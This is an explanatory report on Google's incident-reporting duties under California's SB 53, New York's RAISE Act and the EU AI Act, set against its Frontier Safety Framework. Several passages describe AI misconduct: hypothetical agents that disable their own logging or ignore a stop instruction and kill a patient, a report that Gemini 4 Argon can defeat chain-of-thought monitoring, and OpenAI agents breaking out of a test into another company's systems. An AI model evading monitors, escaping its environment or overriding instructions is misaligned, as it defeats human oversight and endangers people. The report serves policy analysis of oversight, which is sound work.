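# Reporting safety incidents involving Gemini models: Google's legal duties and its Frontier Safety Framework

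## What is a frontier AI incident report, and why does Google owe any?

A frontier AI incident report is a developer's notice to a public authority about a harmful or dangerous event involving one of its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Google develops such models, called Gemini, through its research division Google DeepMind. The European Union has required providers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents since August 2025. California introduced its own reporting requirement in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

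The report can be short. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it arose from internal use of the model. The developer sends the report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the same four items, and reports will go to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. In Europe, reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models.

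### What the reports are for

An authority that hears about an incident early can still act on it. If a model has broken into one hospital's network, a warning within hours lets other hospitals fix the same vulnerability, whereas a warning after two months mostly helps investigators. The California Legislature gave this reason in the opening findings of SB 53, where it wrote that prompt reports keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" (AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same finding, but it lists only monitoring as the government's task and leaves out the assessment and response that California includes. The omission is odd because New York's reporting deadline is much shorter.

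Reports also help an authority spot weaknesses shared by several companies' models. Each developer sees its own failures and few of anyone else's, so it may mistake a shared weakness for a one-off. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual anonymised, aggregated account of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York's office must do the same from 2028. Both states exempt the reports themselves from public records requests, and CalMatters, a California news organisation, pointed out that the public will not be able to tell from the annual account which models were involved.

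Legislators made reporting compulsory partly because companies did little of it voluntarily. Rishi Bommasani, a member of a Stanford group that tracks AI transparency, told CalMatters that only three of 13 companies in a recent study regularly reported incidents. He was also a lead author of the June 2025 report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier, stricter bill. That report listed incident reporting among its near-term priorities, and SB 53 was an attempt to write its recommendations into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

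### Capability thresholds and incidents

Google already had a published protocol for severe risks when these laws arrived. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, is "built primarily around capability thresholds", which describe what a model could do. The main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. For instance, a model reaches the cyber CCL if it helps attackers enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for significant but not severe harm. A model reaches the TCL for stealth and situational awareness when Google can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

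Google's staff look for these levels with tests called early warning evaluations. A model can cross a threshold in a laboratory without hurting anyone or damaging any system.

An incident is something that has happened. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define four kinds of "critical safety incident", and the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an event or malfunction that leads to listed kinds of serious harm. The reporting deadline runs from a reporting trigger, which is either a fact or the developer's knowledge of it. In California, the trigger is the developer's discovery of the incident.

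A model can therefore exceed a CCL without ever being involved in an incident, and a model below every CCL can still escape its developer's control and injure someone. Even if Google classifies every model correctly, it still has to decide whether to report each event. This is difficult for near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or other actual harm, so most near misses don't qualify under those three.

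The remaining kind of incident is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. No injury is required, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. To decide whether a deception meets that standard, a developer has to assess what the model could go on to do, and capability tests like Google's are the natural evidence.

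### Why the laws reach Google

SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. The statute defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (individual calculations). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

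A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Google easily meets this test because affiliates include parent companies, and its parent, Alphabet, takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage catastrophic risk, and send Cal OES regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The statute requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue. CalMatters described the law as reaching only companies above the revenue line, which is right for the framework but not for incident reporting.

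New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025 and rewrote it in March 2026 along the lines of California's law. The compute and revenue tests are now the same, and all frontier developers must report incidents, as in California. New York's law applies only if the model is "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state. Google meets this condition because Gemini is available to anyone in New York with a browser. Large developers must also register with the state by 1 January 2027, through a portal that opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The article uses OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, but the statute names no companies and its tests also cover Google. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

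The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to report incidents. The version adopted in 2024 presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS compares the EU rules with American state legislation up to June 2026 and concludes that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any state law.

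Google has also accepted the EU's preferred way of complying with the Act, a voluntary Code of Practice drafted by 13 independent experts. Providers of general-purpose models can use the Code to show that they meet the Act. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported on 30 July 2025 that Google would sign the Code in full. But Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said in a blog post that the Act and the Code risked slowing the development and deployment of AI in Europe. Emirates 24/7's *Google to sign EU's AI code of practice despite concerns* quotes the post.

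Google's duty to report comes from the Act, not from its signature of the Code. The law firm note Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the Code creates no binding obligations of its own and gives guidance on duties that the Act already imposes. If Google left the Code, it would still have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and it would need another way to show that its reporting was adequate.

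### How much computing went into Gemini?

Two of the three regimes depend entirely on an operation count, and the third depends partly on one. Google does not publish that count for its current models. When Gemini 3 came out, the newsletter *The Memo* (2025) observed that Google was keeping all the model's details confidential. The Frontier Safety Framework gives no compute figure either, and defines frontier models by how their abilities compare with those of other Google models. The conclusion that Gemini meets the thresholds is therefore an inference, though a strong one.

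A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the scale. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) that is active when the model processes a token (a fragment of text), multiplied by the number of tokens:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*The Memo* guessed that Gemini 3 Pro was trained on 100 trillion tokens. If so, the model would pass the European threshold with about 17 billion active parameters and the American one with about 170 billion. Later reinforcement learning would add to the training compute. Google has confirmed neither the token count nor the parameter count, so this calculation shows only that a leading model could cross 10^26 operations without being extraordinary.

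Other evidence supports the same conclusion. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to exceed 10^26 operations, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Epoch counts only models whose compute it can estimate, so it may miss models from secretive developers. Informal estimates based on reports of Google's chip clusters put the largest Gemini model of 2023 slightly under 10^26 operations and the next generation at several times 10^26. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers, but this is weaker evidence because companies divide their capacity among research, training and serving customers, and the share used for any one model can't be worked out from the total.

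Google's largest current models probably meet the European threshold and very probably exceed the American one. Google signed the whole Code, including the part for models with systemic risk, which is consistent with this.

It is less certain whether the smaller Gemini models count as frontier models, and for them the missing computing figure could matter. One model above 10^26 operations is enough to make Google a frontier developer, but the duty in both states covers only incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". An incident involving a small Gemini model might therefore fall outside it. California encourages developers to report such incidents but does not require it. Developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of a larger one, and neither statute specifies whether the larger model's computing then counts towards the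 smaller one's total. Google could determine which of its models are covered, but outsiders mostly could not. SB 53 acknowledges this difficulty by requiring California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions each year, to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

### From the first framework to the RAISE Act

Google DeepMind lists the dates of its framework's four versions on its website. New York's legislative dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The European enforcement date comes from *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

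| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Google publishes version 1.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework |
| 4 February 2025 | Version 2.0 |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission receives the final Code of Practice |
| 30 July 2025 | Google says that it will sign the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 22 September 2025 | Version 3.0 of Google's framework |
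| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act |
| 17 April 2026 | Version 3.1 of Google's framework |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce the rules for new models; older models follow a year later |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect |

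Google published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework a week before California enacted SB 53, so version 3.1 is the first it has published with the state's reporting duty in force. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to meet the Californian and European rules. Google appears not to have done so, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, who tentatively welcomed the choice. If Google has no separate document, version 3.1 must serve as both its own safety protocol and the frontier AI framework that California requires, including the part on identifying and responding to critical safety incidents.

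## What does Google's framework say about incidents, and what must it say?

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework is 20 pages long and uses the word "incident" four times. In three places, Google DeepMind explains that it learns from incidents, and in the fourth it gives an example of good security. None of these passages describes what staff do when an incident occurs. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its approach to handling incidents, so these passages are the ones to compare with the statute.

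### Where the framework mentions incidents

The fullest passage is in section 1.3.2, on how Google assesses a model's risk before adding safeguards. It concerns post-market monitoring, the watch that a company keeps on a product after release. Google DeepMind writes that it strives to learn from this monitoring, "including as part of our detection, mitigation, response and/or reporting of incidents" in its risk domains. Those domains are:

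- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- machine learning research and misalignment, which covers models that speed up AI development or act against their developer's intentions.

The sentence presupposes that Google detects, handles and reports incidents. But Google promises in it only to try to learn, and does not explain how it does the rest. Google does not mention reporting an incident anywhere else in the framework, and here it does not say who would receive the report.

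Sections 2.1.2, on misuse, and 3.1.2, on misalignment, describe in almost identical paragraphs how Google keeps its risk documents up to date. Before releasing a model that has reached a CCL or TCL, staff write a residual risk assessment, which estimates the risk left after safeguards. If the model has reached a CCL, they add a safety case, a structured argument that the severe risks are acceptably low. After release, information about incidents may lead Google to revise these documents or the safeguards. Staff then send any material change in a safety case to "the appropriate governance function" for review.

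This is a sensible loop, but it covers only models that have reached one of Google's levels. A model that has reached none of them has no residual risk assessment or safety case to revise. If such a model is involved in an incident, only section 1.3.2's general statement about learning applies.

When Google decides how strong a model's safeguards must be, its staff may also consider "the historical incidence and severity of related events". Frequent attempts at misuse are a reason for stronger safeguards. Infrequent attempts can justify weaker ones, so if Google's monitoring misses attacks, the low count will wrongly support weaker safeguards on the next model. This gives Google a practical reason, besides its legal duties, to detect incidents well.

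The remaining mention is in the section on security. Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that reach a misuse CCL, to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals from stealing or altering the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The measures at this level may include "proactive threat hunting with 24/7 incident response capabilities", which Google offers as an example, not a commitment. A team that works around the clock would help with a theft of weights, and perhaps with other emergencies. But the level is meant to protect the weights, not to handle cases where a Gemini model injures someone while running normally in a customer's account.

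Google also uses the term "response plan", which readers could mistake for an incident procedure. A response plan follows a test result, whether or not anything has gone wrong. When a model reaches an alert threshold, which Google sets slightly below a CCL, staff work out how close the model is to the CCL and which safeguards it needs.

### Who decides, and how staff escalate

Section 4.1, on governance, is new in version 3.1 and has three sentences. Google DeepMind writes that it has a comprehensive governance structure and has allocated responsibilities at every level, and that its legal, compliance and safety reviews come "with escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight".

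The GovAI commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this section of the framework thin. Google does not explain who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The commentary also finds external accountability still limited, because Google promises to involve outside experts "as needed" without specifying when, in what role, or with what information.

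Those criticisms concern decisions about releasing models, but the gaps matter at least as much during an incident, when staff have less time to find out who is in charge. Google ties its escalation procedures to reviews, so it is unclear whether they cover live incidents.

**Example – An agent that disables its own logging**

If a Gemini agent working on an internal coding project tried to deceive Google by switching off part of the system that records its actions, the event might be a critical safety incident under SB 53.

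After an incident, someone has to preserve the remaining records, decide whether the agent keeps running, and find a lawyer who knows the reporting rules. Google may well have an internal procedure for this, but its published framework does not describe one. The closest passage is Section 3.1.2, which lists "monitoring and escalation" among the possible safeguards for models that reach Google's misalignment or research levels, without giving any steps.

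The commentator also points out that version 3.1 refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". The wider term is better for incidents because customers use Gemini through many Google products, and the staff who first hear of a problem may work on one of those products rather than in the research division. But it also makes the missing detail more important, since a report may have to pass through several parts of the company before it reaches someone who can act on it.

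### The promise to inform governments

Section 5.2 contains Google's only commitment to tell governments about a danger, and the commitment is narrow. Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities if it assesses that a model has reached a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

The model must have reached a CCL, and Google must have made that assessment itself. An outside researcher's finding or an injury would not be enough. Reaching a TCL would not be enough either, because the clause mentions only CCLs, the higher tier.

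The risk must also be unmitigated. Under the framework's other rules, Google should not release a model in that condition, because it must find the remaining risk acceptable before deploying the model externally. The clause therefore applies mainly when Google is still developing the model, when safeguards have failed after release, or when someone has stolen the weights. When Google judges whether a risk is acceptable, it may also consider whether other companies' public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. If Google accepts a risk on that basis, it is unlikely to tell a government that the same risk is unmitigated.

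The risk must be material to "overall public safety". Google does not define the phrase, but it suggests that the risk must be to the population at large, so a single death might not qualify. Finally, sharing the information must help make frontier AI safer, and Google again decides whether it does.

Even when all of this is true, Google only "aims" to share. It uses firmer language elsewhere. For example, it says it "will carry out" periodic risk assessments of any model that reaches the TCL for stealth and situational awareness.

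The information that Google might share is also the wrong kind for an incident report. A report to California must describe an event, but the clause lists only the model's characteristics, evaluation results and the company's mitigation plans.

**Example – A death involving a model below every CCL**

Suppose a hospital uses a Gemini agent to manage its pharmacy stock. Google has tested the model and found it below every critical capability level (CCL). The agent ignores a pharmacist's instruction to stop and substitutes one drug for another, and a patient dies.

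The disclosure clause does not apply, because the model has not reached a CCL. If the model is also below the TCLs, the framework classes its risk as acceptable because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. Google might still have to report the death to California, where critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury.

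**Example – A dangerous model that has harmed nobody**

Before releasing a new model, Google's testers find that it has reached the cyber CCL. They also find that simple prompts defeat its safeguards and that the risk to the public is material. Nobody outside the company has used the model.

Here the clause does apply, and Google would aim to inform a government even though no incident has occurred. The clause is a promise to warn about dangerous models, which is useful but different from incident reporting.

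A recent release shows that the clause may rarely apply, even to dangerous abilities. In October 2026, Google published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* on its new frontier model. In the report's summary, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological information and the TCL for stealth. Google adds that it has put mitigations in place.

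On that account, the model may be approaching two CCLs but has not definitely reached either, and the risks are no longer unmitigated. Google could therefore conclude that section 5.2 did not require it even to aim to tell a government. It may have briefed governments anyway, since the framework allows it to involve them "where appropriate".

### What the framework leaves out

A member of staff who turned to version 3.1 during an incident would need several things that Google DeepMind does not provide:

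- A definition of an incident. The glossary explains more than 20 terms, including four kinds of deployment, but "incident" is not one of them. Staff cannot tell whether a near miss counts.
- Severity levels. Google distinguishes "significant" harm from "severe" harm, but it uses the distinction to classify what models could do. It has no published scale for events. The GovAI commentator adds that, for CBRN risks, Google does not explain how the two degrees of harm differ in practice.
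- A responsible person or team. Decisions go to "the appropriate governance function", which Google never names.
- A deadline. Google sets no time limit for investigating an event, informing senior managers or notifying an authority. The only fixed interval in the document is for the review of the framework itself, at least once a year.
- A named authority. "Appropriate government authorities" could mean Cal OES, the AI Office, a national security agency or the police.

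Google also does not explain how it would preserve evidence, or when it would suspend or withdraw a model that had caused harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes recommendations related to both subjects. It recommends that legislators specify what data developers must keep, and require developers to plan how to fix a failure and to show that they have done so. These are proposals for future rules, so Google is not breaking any law by leaving the subjects out.

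Google's three statements about learning from incidents all concern post-market monitoring. The third also covers some internal uses of a model, because the process in section 3.1.2 includes high-risk internal deployments such as automating AI research. But that process starts when a model is deployed, so it would be a poor fit for an incident during training or testing. GovAI reports that AI agents have recently broken out of testing environments and into other companies' systems, and it recommends that reporting rules cover training, evaluation and internal use.

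### How the wording changed between versions

The framework's treatment of incidents has grown since 2025, while its detail on who makes decisions has shrunk.

| Subject | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Misuse and attempted misuse help staff review safeguards | No mention | Three passages on learning from incidents, and one security example |
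| Decision-makers | Three named councils | Unnamed governance bodies | A governance section without names |
| Telling governments | Google aims to share information about an unmitigated, material risk from a model at a CCL | Same conditions | Same conditions |
| Ability to evade oversight | A CCL | An "illustrative" CCL | A TCL |

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) gave examples of the bodies that would review and approve a response plan: its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also check periodically how the company was implementing the framework. Google dropped the names in version 3.0 and did not restore them when it added a governance section in version 3.1, so the current framework gives less information about who is in charge than the February 2025 version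 did.

In version 2.0, Google also said it might pause deployment or further development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The two later versions omit that statement. Both still require an internal body to approve the remaining risk before a model's release, so the omission matters less than it seems to. But incidents often happen after release, and the approval step does not cover when staff should withdraw a model.

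The disclosure clause has barely changed. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind replaced "information" with "relevant information" and changed the purpose of sharing from developing safe AI to the safety of frontier AI. The conditions are the same in all three versions, so Google wrote them before California enacted SB 53 and kept them after it took effect. This is good evidence that Google does not intend the clause as its incident reporting procedure, and it would be unfair to criticise it as a failed attempt at one.

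One change in version 3.1 made the clause narrower. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 included a CCL called "Instrumental Reasoning Level 1". Version 3.1 keeps its definition almost word for word but attaches it to the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. Section 5.2 covers only CCLs, so a model with this ability no longer meets the clause's opening condition.

The practical effect may be slight, since Google described the misalignment CCLs in version 3.0 as illustrative and did not tie them to its rules on acceptable risk. Still, the ability to evade oversight is the capability most closely related to critical safety incidents in which a model deceives its developer. The GovAI commentator calls this arguably the most important TCL to get right, and criticises its definition as vague because Google does not make clear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

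Google did not present any of this as a change to how it handles incidents. Version 3.1 ends with a list of six changes, including the new governance section and "more detail on our risk management process", but none mentions incidents. In a short note added to its blog post on version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) presented the TCLs as the main news.

### What SB 53 requires Google to publish

Section 22757.12(a) of SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. The two relevant here are "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" (paragraph (8)) and the internal governance practices by which the developer ensures it carries out the framework's other processes (paragraph (9)).

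Google does not mention SB 53 in the text of version 3.1, but several of the revisions resemble the statute closely:

- Paragraph (7) covers securing model weights against unauthorised modification as well as transfer. In version 3.0, Google's security measures were intended to prevent theft of the weights. In version 3.1 they are intended to prevent theft "or unauthorized modification".
- Paragraph (6) asks how a developer determines that it has substantially modified a model. Version 3.1 introduces a test for "a substantial modification", a term that version 3.0 did not use.
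- Paragraph (9) refers to governance practices that ensure implementation of "these processes". In the new section 4.1, Google describes a structure designed to ensure "robust implementation of the processes" in the framework.

Google's staff probably consulted the statute when they revised the document, although the EU's Code of Practice includes some of the same provisions and could explain part of the resemblance. If they did consult the statute, they probably added the words "detection, mitigation, response and/or reporting of incidents" to section 1.3.2 to address paragraph (8).

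Version 3.1 of the framework arguably says enough about incidents to satisfy the statute. The statute requires an approach rather than a procedure, and it doesn't prescribe a minimum length, a timetable, a set of severity levels or a named contact. Read generously, version 3.1 contains an approach: Google monitors its models after release, detects and responds to incidents in its risk domains, reports some of them, and uses what it learns to revise its safeguards. Google's duty to report an incident comes from a separate part of the statute and applies whether or not the framework mentions it.

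The case against Google's compliance starts with the statute's requirement that the framework describe *how* the developer approaches each subject. Google covers incident response in part of one sentence, in a passage about learning, where it names four activities without describing any of them. The framework describes its approach to other subjects in more detail. Its process for deployment safeguards has three numbered steps and five factors for staff to weigh when they assess misuse. For the security of model weights, it recommends a level for each CCL and gives its reasons.

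That comparison makes the generous reading hard to accept. The framework shows that Google has thought about incidents, but a regulator could not learn from it how the company identifies or responds to one. Google's answer to paragraph (9) is stronger in form because governance has its own section, but that section mostly asserts that good governance exists.

Google has also not linked its wording to the statute's definition. The framework refers to incidents "relating to our frontier safety risk domains", whereas paragraph (8) concerns critical safety incidents. The two categories overlap a good deal, and a loss of control, for instance, would fall under misalignment. But staff who worked only from the framework would not learn that California has its own definition, or that an event might meet it.

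The statute gives Google a reason to be brief, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes or risk a penalty. If Google promised to escalate every suspected incident within 24 hours, taking two days would be a breach. A promise to "strive" or to "aim" is much harder to breach. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend the vaguer verbs, and other developers face the same incentive.

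Secrecy is a weaker explanation. Some details of incident response should stay private, such as which signals set off an alarm, because attackers could use them. SB 53 lets a developer redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them as far as those concerns permit. Version 3.1 has no marked redactions. Google could publish the outline of a procedure and withhold the sensitive parts.

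### One framework or two

Anthropic has a separate compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, as does OpenAI, whose Frontier Governance Framework dates from May 2026. Google knew of Anthropic's approach. In a footnote to version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's announcement of its SB 53 framework as part of the wider discussion that informed the text. Version 3.0 cited Anthropic's voluntary safety policy in the same place.

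At the end of July 2026, Google DeepMind's website listed version 3.1 as the latest version of its framework and did not list a companion document. The October report on Gemini 4 Argon still uses the TCLs that version 3.1 introduced.

The GovAI commentator's support for Google's single document follows from an earlier article, written with colleagues, which argued that companies did not need separate safety and compliance frameworks. This view has some merit, because a single document gives staff one set of rules, and SB 53's duty to comply covers everything in it that concerns catastrophic risk. A company with two documents can put its more ambitious promises in the voluntary one, where the law may not reach them, and limit the compliance document to the legal minimum.

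The drawback is that Google's framework began as a way to classify models' abilities, and the company has had to fit a duty about incidents into it. A document organized around the statute's ten subjects would naturally have a section on incidents.

But a single framework can have such a section too. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has published a template for a safety and security framework, last updated on 18 November 2025. The template covers risk assessment, mitigation and "serious incident response readiness" in one document. It draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, with SB 53 as a secondary source.

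METR warns that the template may not fully comply with either set of rules, and does not recommend it as the best current practice. Even so, the template was available five months before Google published version 3.1. Google could have added a similar heading without writing a second framework, so its choice of a single document does not explain why it wrote so little about incidents.

### Response processes outside the framework

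Google presents its framework as a complement to its other safety practices, some of which would help it find and handle an incident. In its annual account of responsible AI, Google (2026) describes continuous monitoring by automated systems and human reviewers after launch. Staff ask users for feedback, evaluate log data, and follow reports on social media and from trusted partners. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves each model's release.

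This monitoring is a plausible way to learn about misuse by the public. Google says it monitors to improve its models and products and to detect behaviour that suggests misuse of its *consumer* products, so the monitoring may work less well for a business customer's agent or a model Google uses internally. The Launch Review forum makes its decisions before release, and Google does not describe any role for it if something goes wrong later.

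The October report on Gemini 4 Argon comes closer to describing incident response. thezvi describes a system in which automated monitors check the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. An alert activates a dedicated response team. Google calls this "a comprehensive agent monitoring and response platform". Google also monitors for misuse after launch and acts against the accounts of people who misuse the model.

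By October 2026 Google had publicly disclosed that it had a response team for misbehaving agents, but the framework it had published six months earlier does not mention one. Google could argue that the framework should be read together with the report that disclosed the team, since SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as documented technical and organisational protocols and does not require them all to be in one document. That argument has some force, but the report covers a single model, and the statute requires a framework that applies to all of a large developer's frontier models. Google could resolve the question by including a short description of the team in the next version of the framework.

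The monitors also have limits. According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a motive, although it then performs worse on hard tasks. Google avoids training the model directly against its monitors, because that could teach it to hide its reasoning. Monitoring the model's actions can also catch what its reasoning conceals. Even with both kinds of monitoring, a model that deceives its developer may not set off an alert, and the response team would then not know there was an incident.

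## What must Google report to the European Union's AI Office?

Google's duty to report incidents in Europe comes from Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, which covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They must do this "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in days.

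The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing procedure in Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter, which deals with serious incidents. The commitment's four measures cover how a provider finds incidents, what it reports, how quickly it reports, and how long it keeps the records.

The chairs who led the drafting named Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of the models they had in mind. *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reproduces their statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro was on the European market before the rules began to apply in August 2025, so Google has until August 2027 to make that model comply. Later Gemini models have no grace period.

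### The Act's definition of a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four outcomes. The law firm note DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) quotes the definition. The outcomes are:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
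- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An incident is serious in the European sense only if it has harmed a person, a right or a thing. An alarming test result or a failed attack doesn't qualify. The European list also has no equivalent of California's category for a model that deceives its developer, so an agent that switched off its own logging but harmed nobody would probably not have caused a serious incident.

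The word "indirectly" widens the definition to include incidents in which the AI does not control any equipment itself. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, an article in a Polish legal newspaper, gives the example of a person who relies on a faulty AI output and does serious harm as a result.

Part of the definition fits general-purpose models badly because it refers to an AI *system*, meaning a product built around a model, whereas Article 55 applies to the provider of the *model*. Google often provides both, as with the Gemini app, but a hospital or a bank can also build its own system on Gemini. Under the Code, the test is therefore whether the provider's model was involved in the incident, regardless of who built the product.

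DLA Piper also observes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague. For instance, a blackout that engineers repair within a day is serious but may not be irreversible. A blackout that isn't irreversible would count only if it also led to another of the outcomes, such as a death.

OpenAI's recent conduct gives some idea of how providers read the reporting threshold. In July 2026, its models broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. Independent researchers say OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* on 18 September. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks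 and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit vulnerabilities. Euractiv suggests that the company may be reading the duty fairly narrowly, and adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported a third case. Between May and July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki as a noticeboard. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), a Commission spokesman speaking about the wiki confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. The compliance consultant Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, concluded that OpenAI had reported an event below the legal threshold, since nobody had died and no critical infrastructure had stopped. But Euractiv states that OpenAI did not report the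 wiki incident. The accounts seem to rest on the same remarks, and the spokesman may have meant the Hugging Face report. The wiki incident is therefore poor evidence that providers report more than the law requires.

### How Google should look for incidents

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users, customers and companies that modify the model to report incidents, by telling them about any direct channels to the provider or to the authorities.

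The Code is less strict about the provider's own monitoring. Signatories need only "consider" the example methods for post-release monitoring listed in Measure 3.5 of the same chapter. Hennis notes that one of these is to watch software repositories, known malware and public forums for patterns of use.

A provider also has to keep records before anything goes wrong. Samwald and colleagues explain in the recitals to the chapter that the relevant information is often scattered, and that a provider may have lost or overwritten some of it by the time it learns of an incident. A developer that deletes an agent's logs after a few days may be unable to reconstruct what the agent did a month earlier.

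Measure 9.4 sets the retention period at five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. If a record from 2027 helps to explain an incident in 2029, Google would have to keep it until 2034.

### What a report must contain

Measure 9.2 lists nine kinds of information. The first report must cover seven of them:

- the start and end dates of the incident, or the best estimates
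- the harm, and the victim or group affected
- the chain of events that led to the incident
- the model involved
- the material available on the model's involvement
- what the provider has done or intends to do in response
- what, if anything, the provider recommends that the authorities do.

The other two can follow later. One is a root cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The other is any related pattern the provider has found in its monitoring, such as data on near misses.

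The Code requires considerably more information than the four items that California and New York require, but the level of detail depends on the severity of the incident. Signatories report to the best of their knowledge and record any information they do not yet have as missing. Google therefore could not fairly delay a first report just because its engineers were still looking for the cause.

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes it as a way to show compliance with Article 55(1)(c), with fields that follow Commitment 9. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* finds one practical flaw in the form, the lack of a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Google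 could add this label itself.

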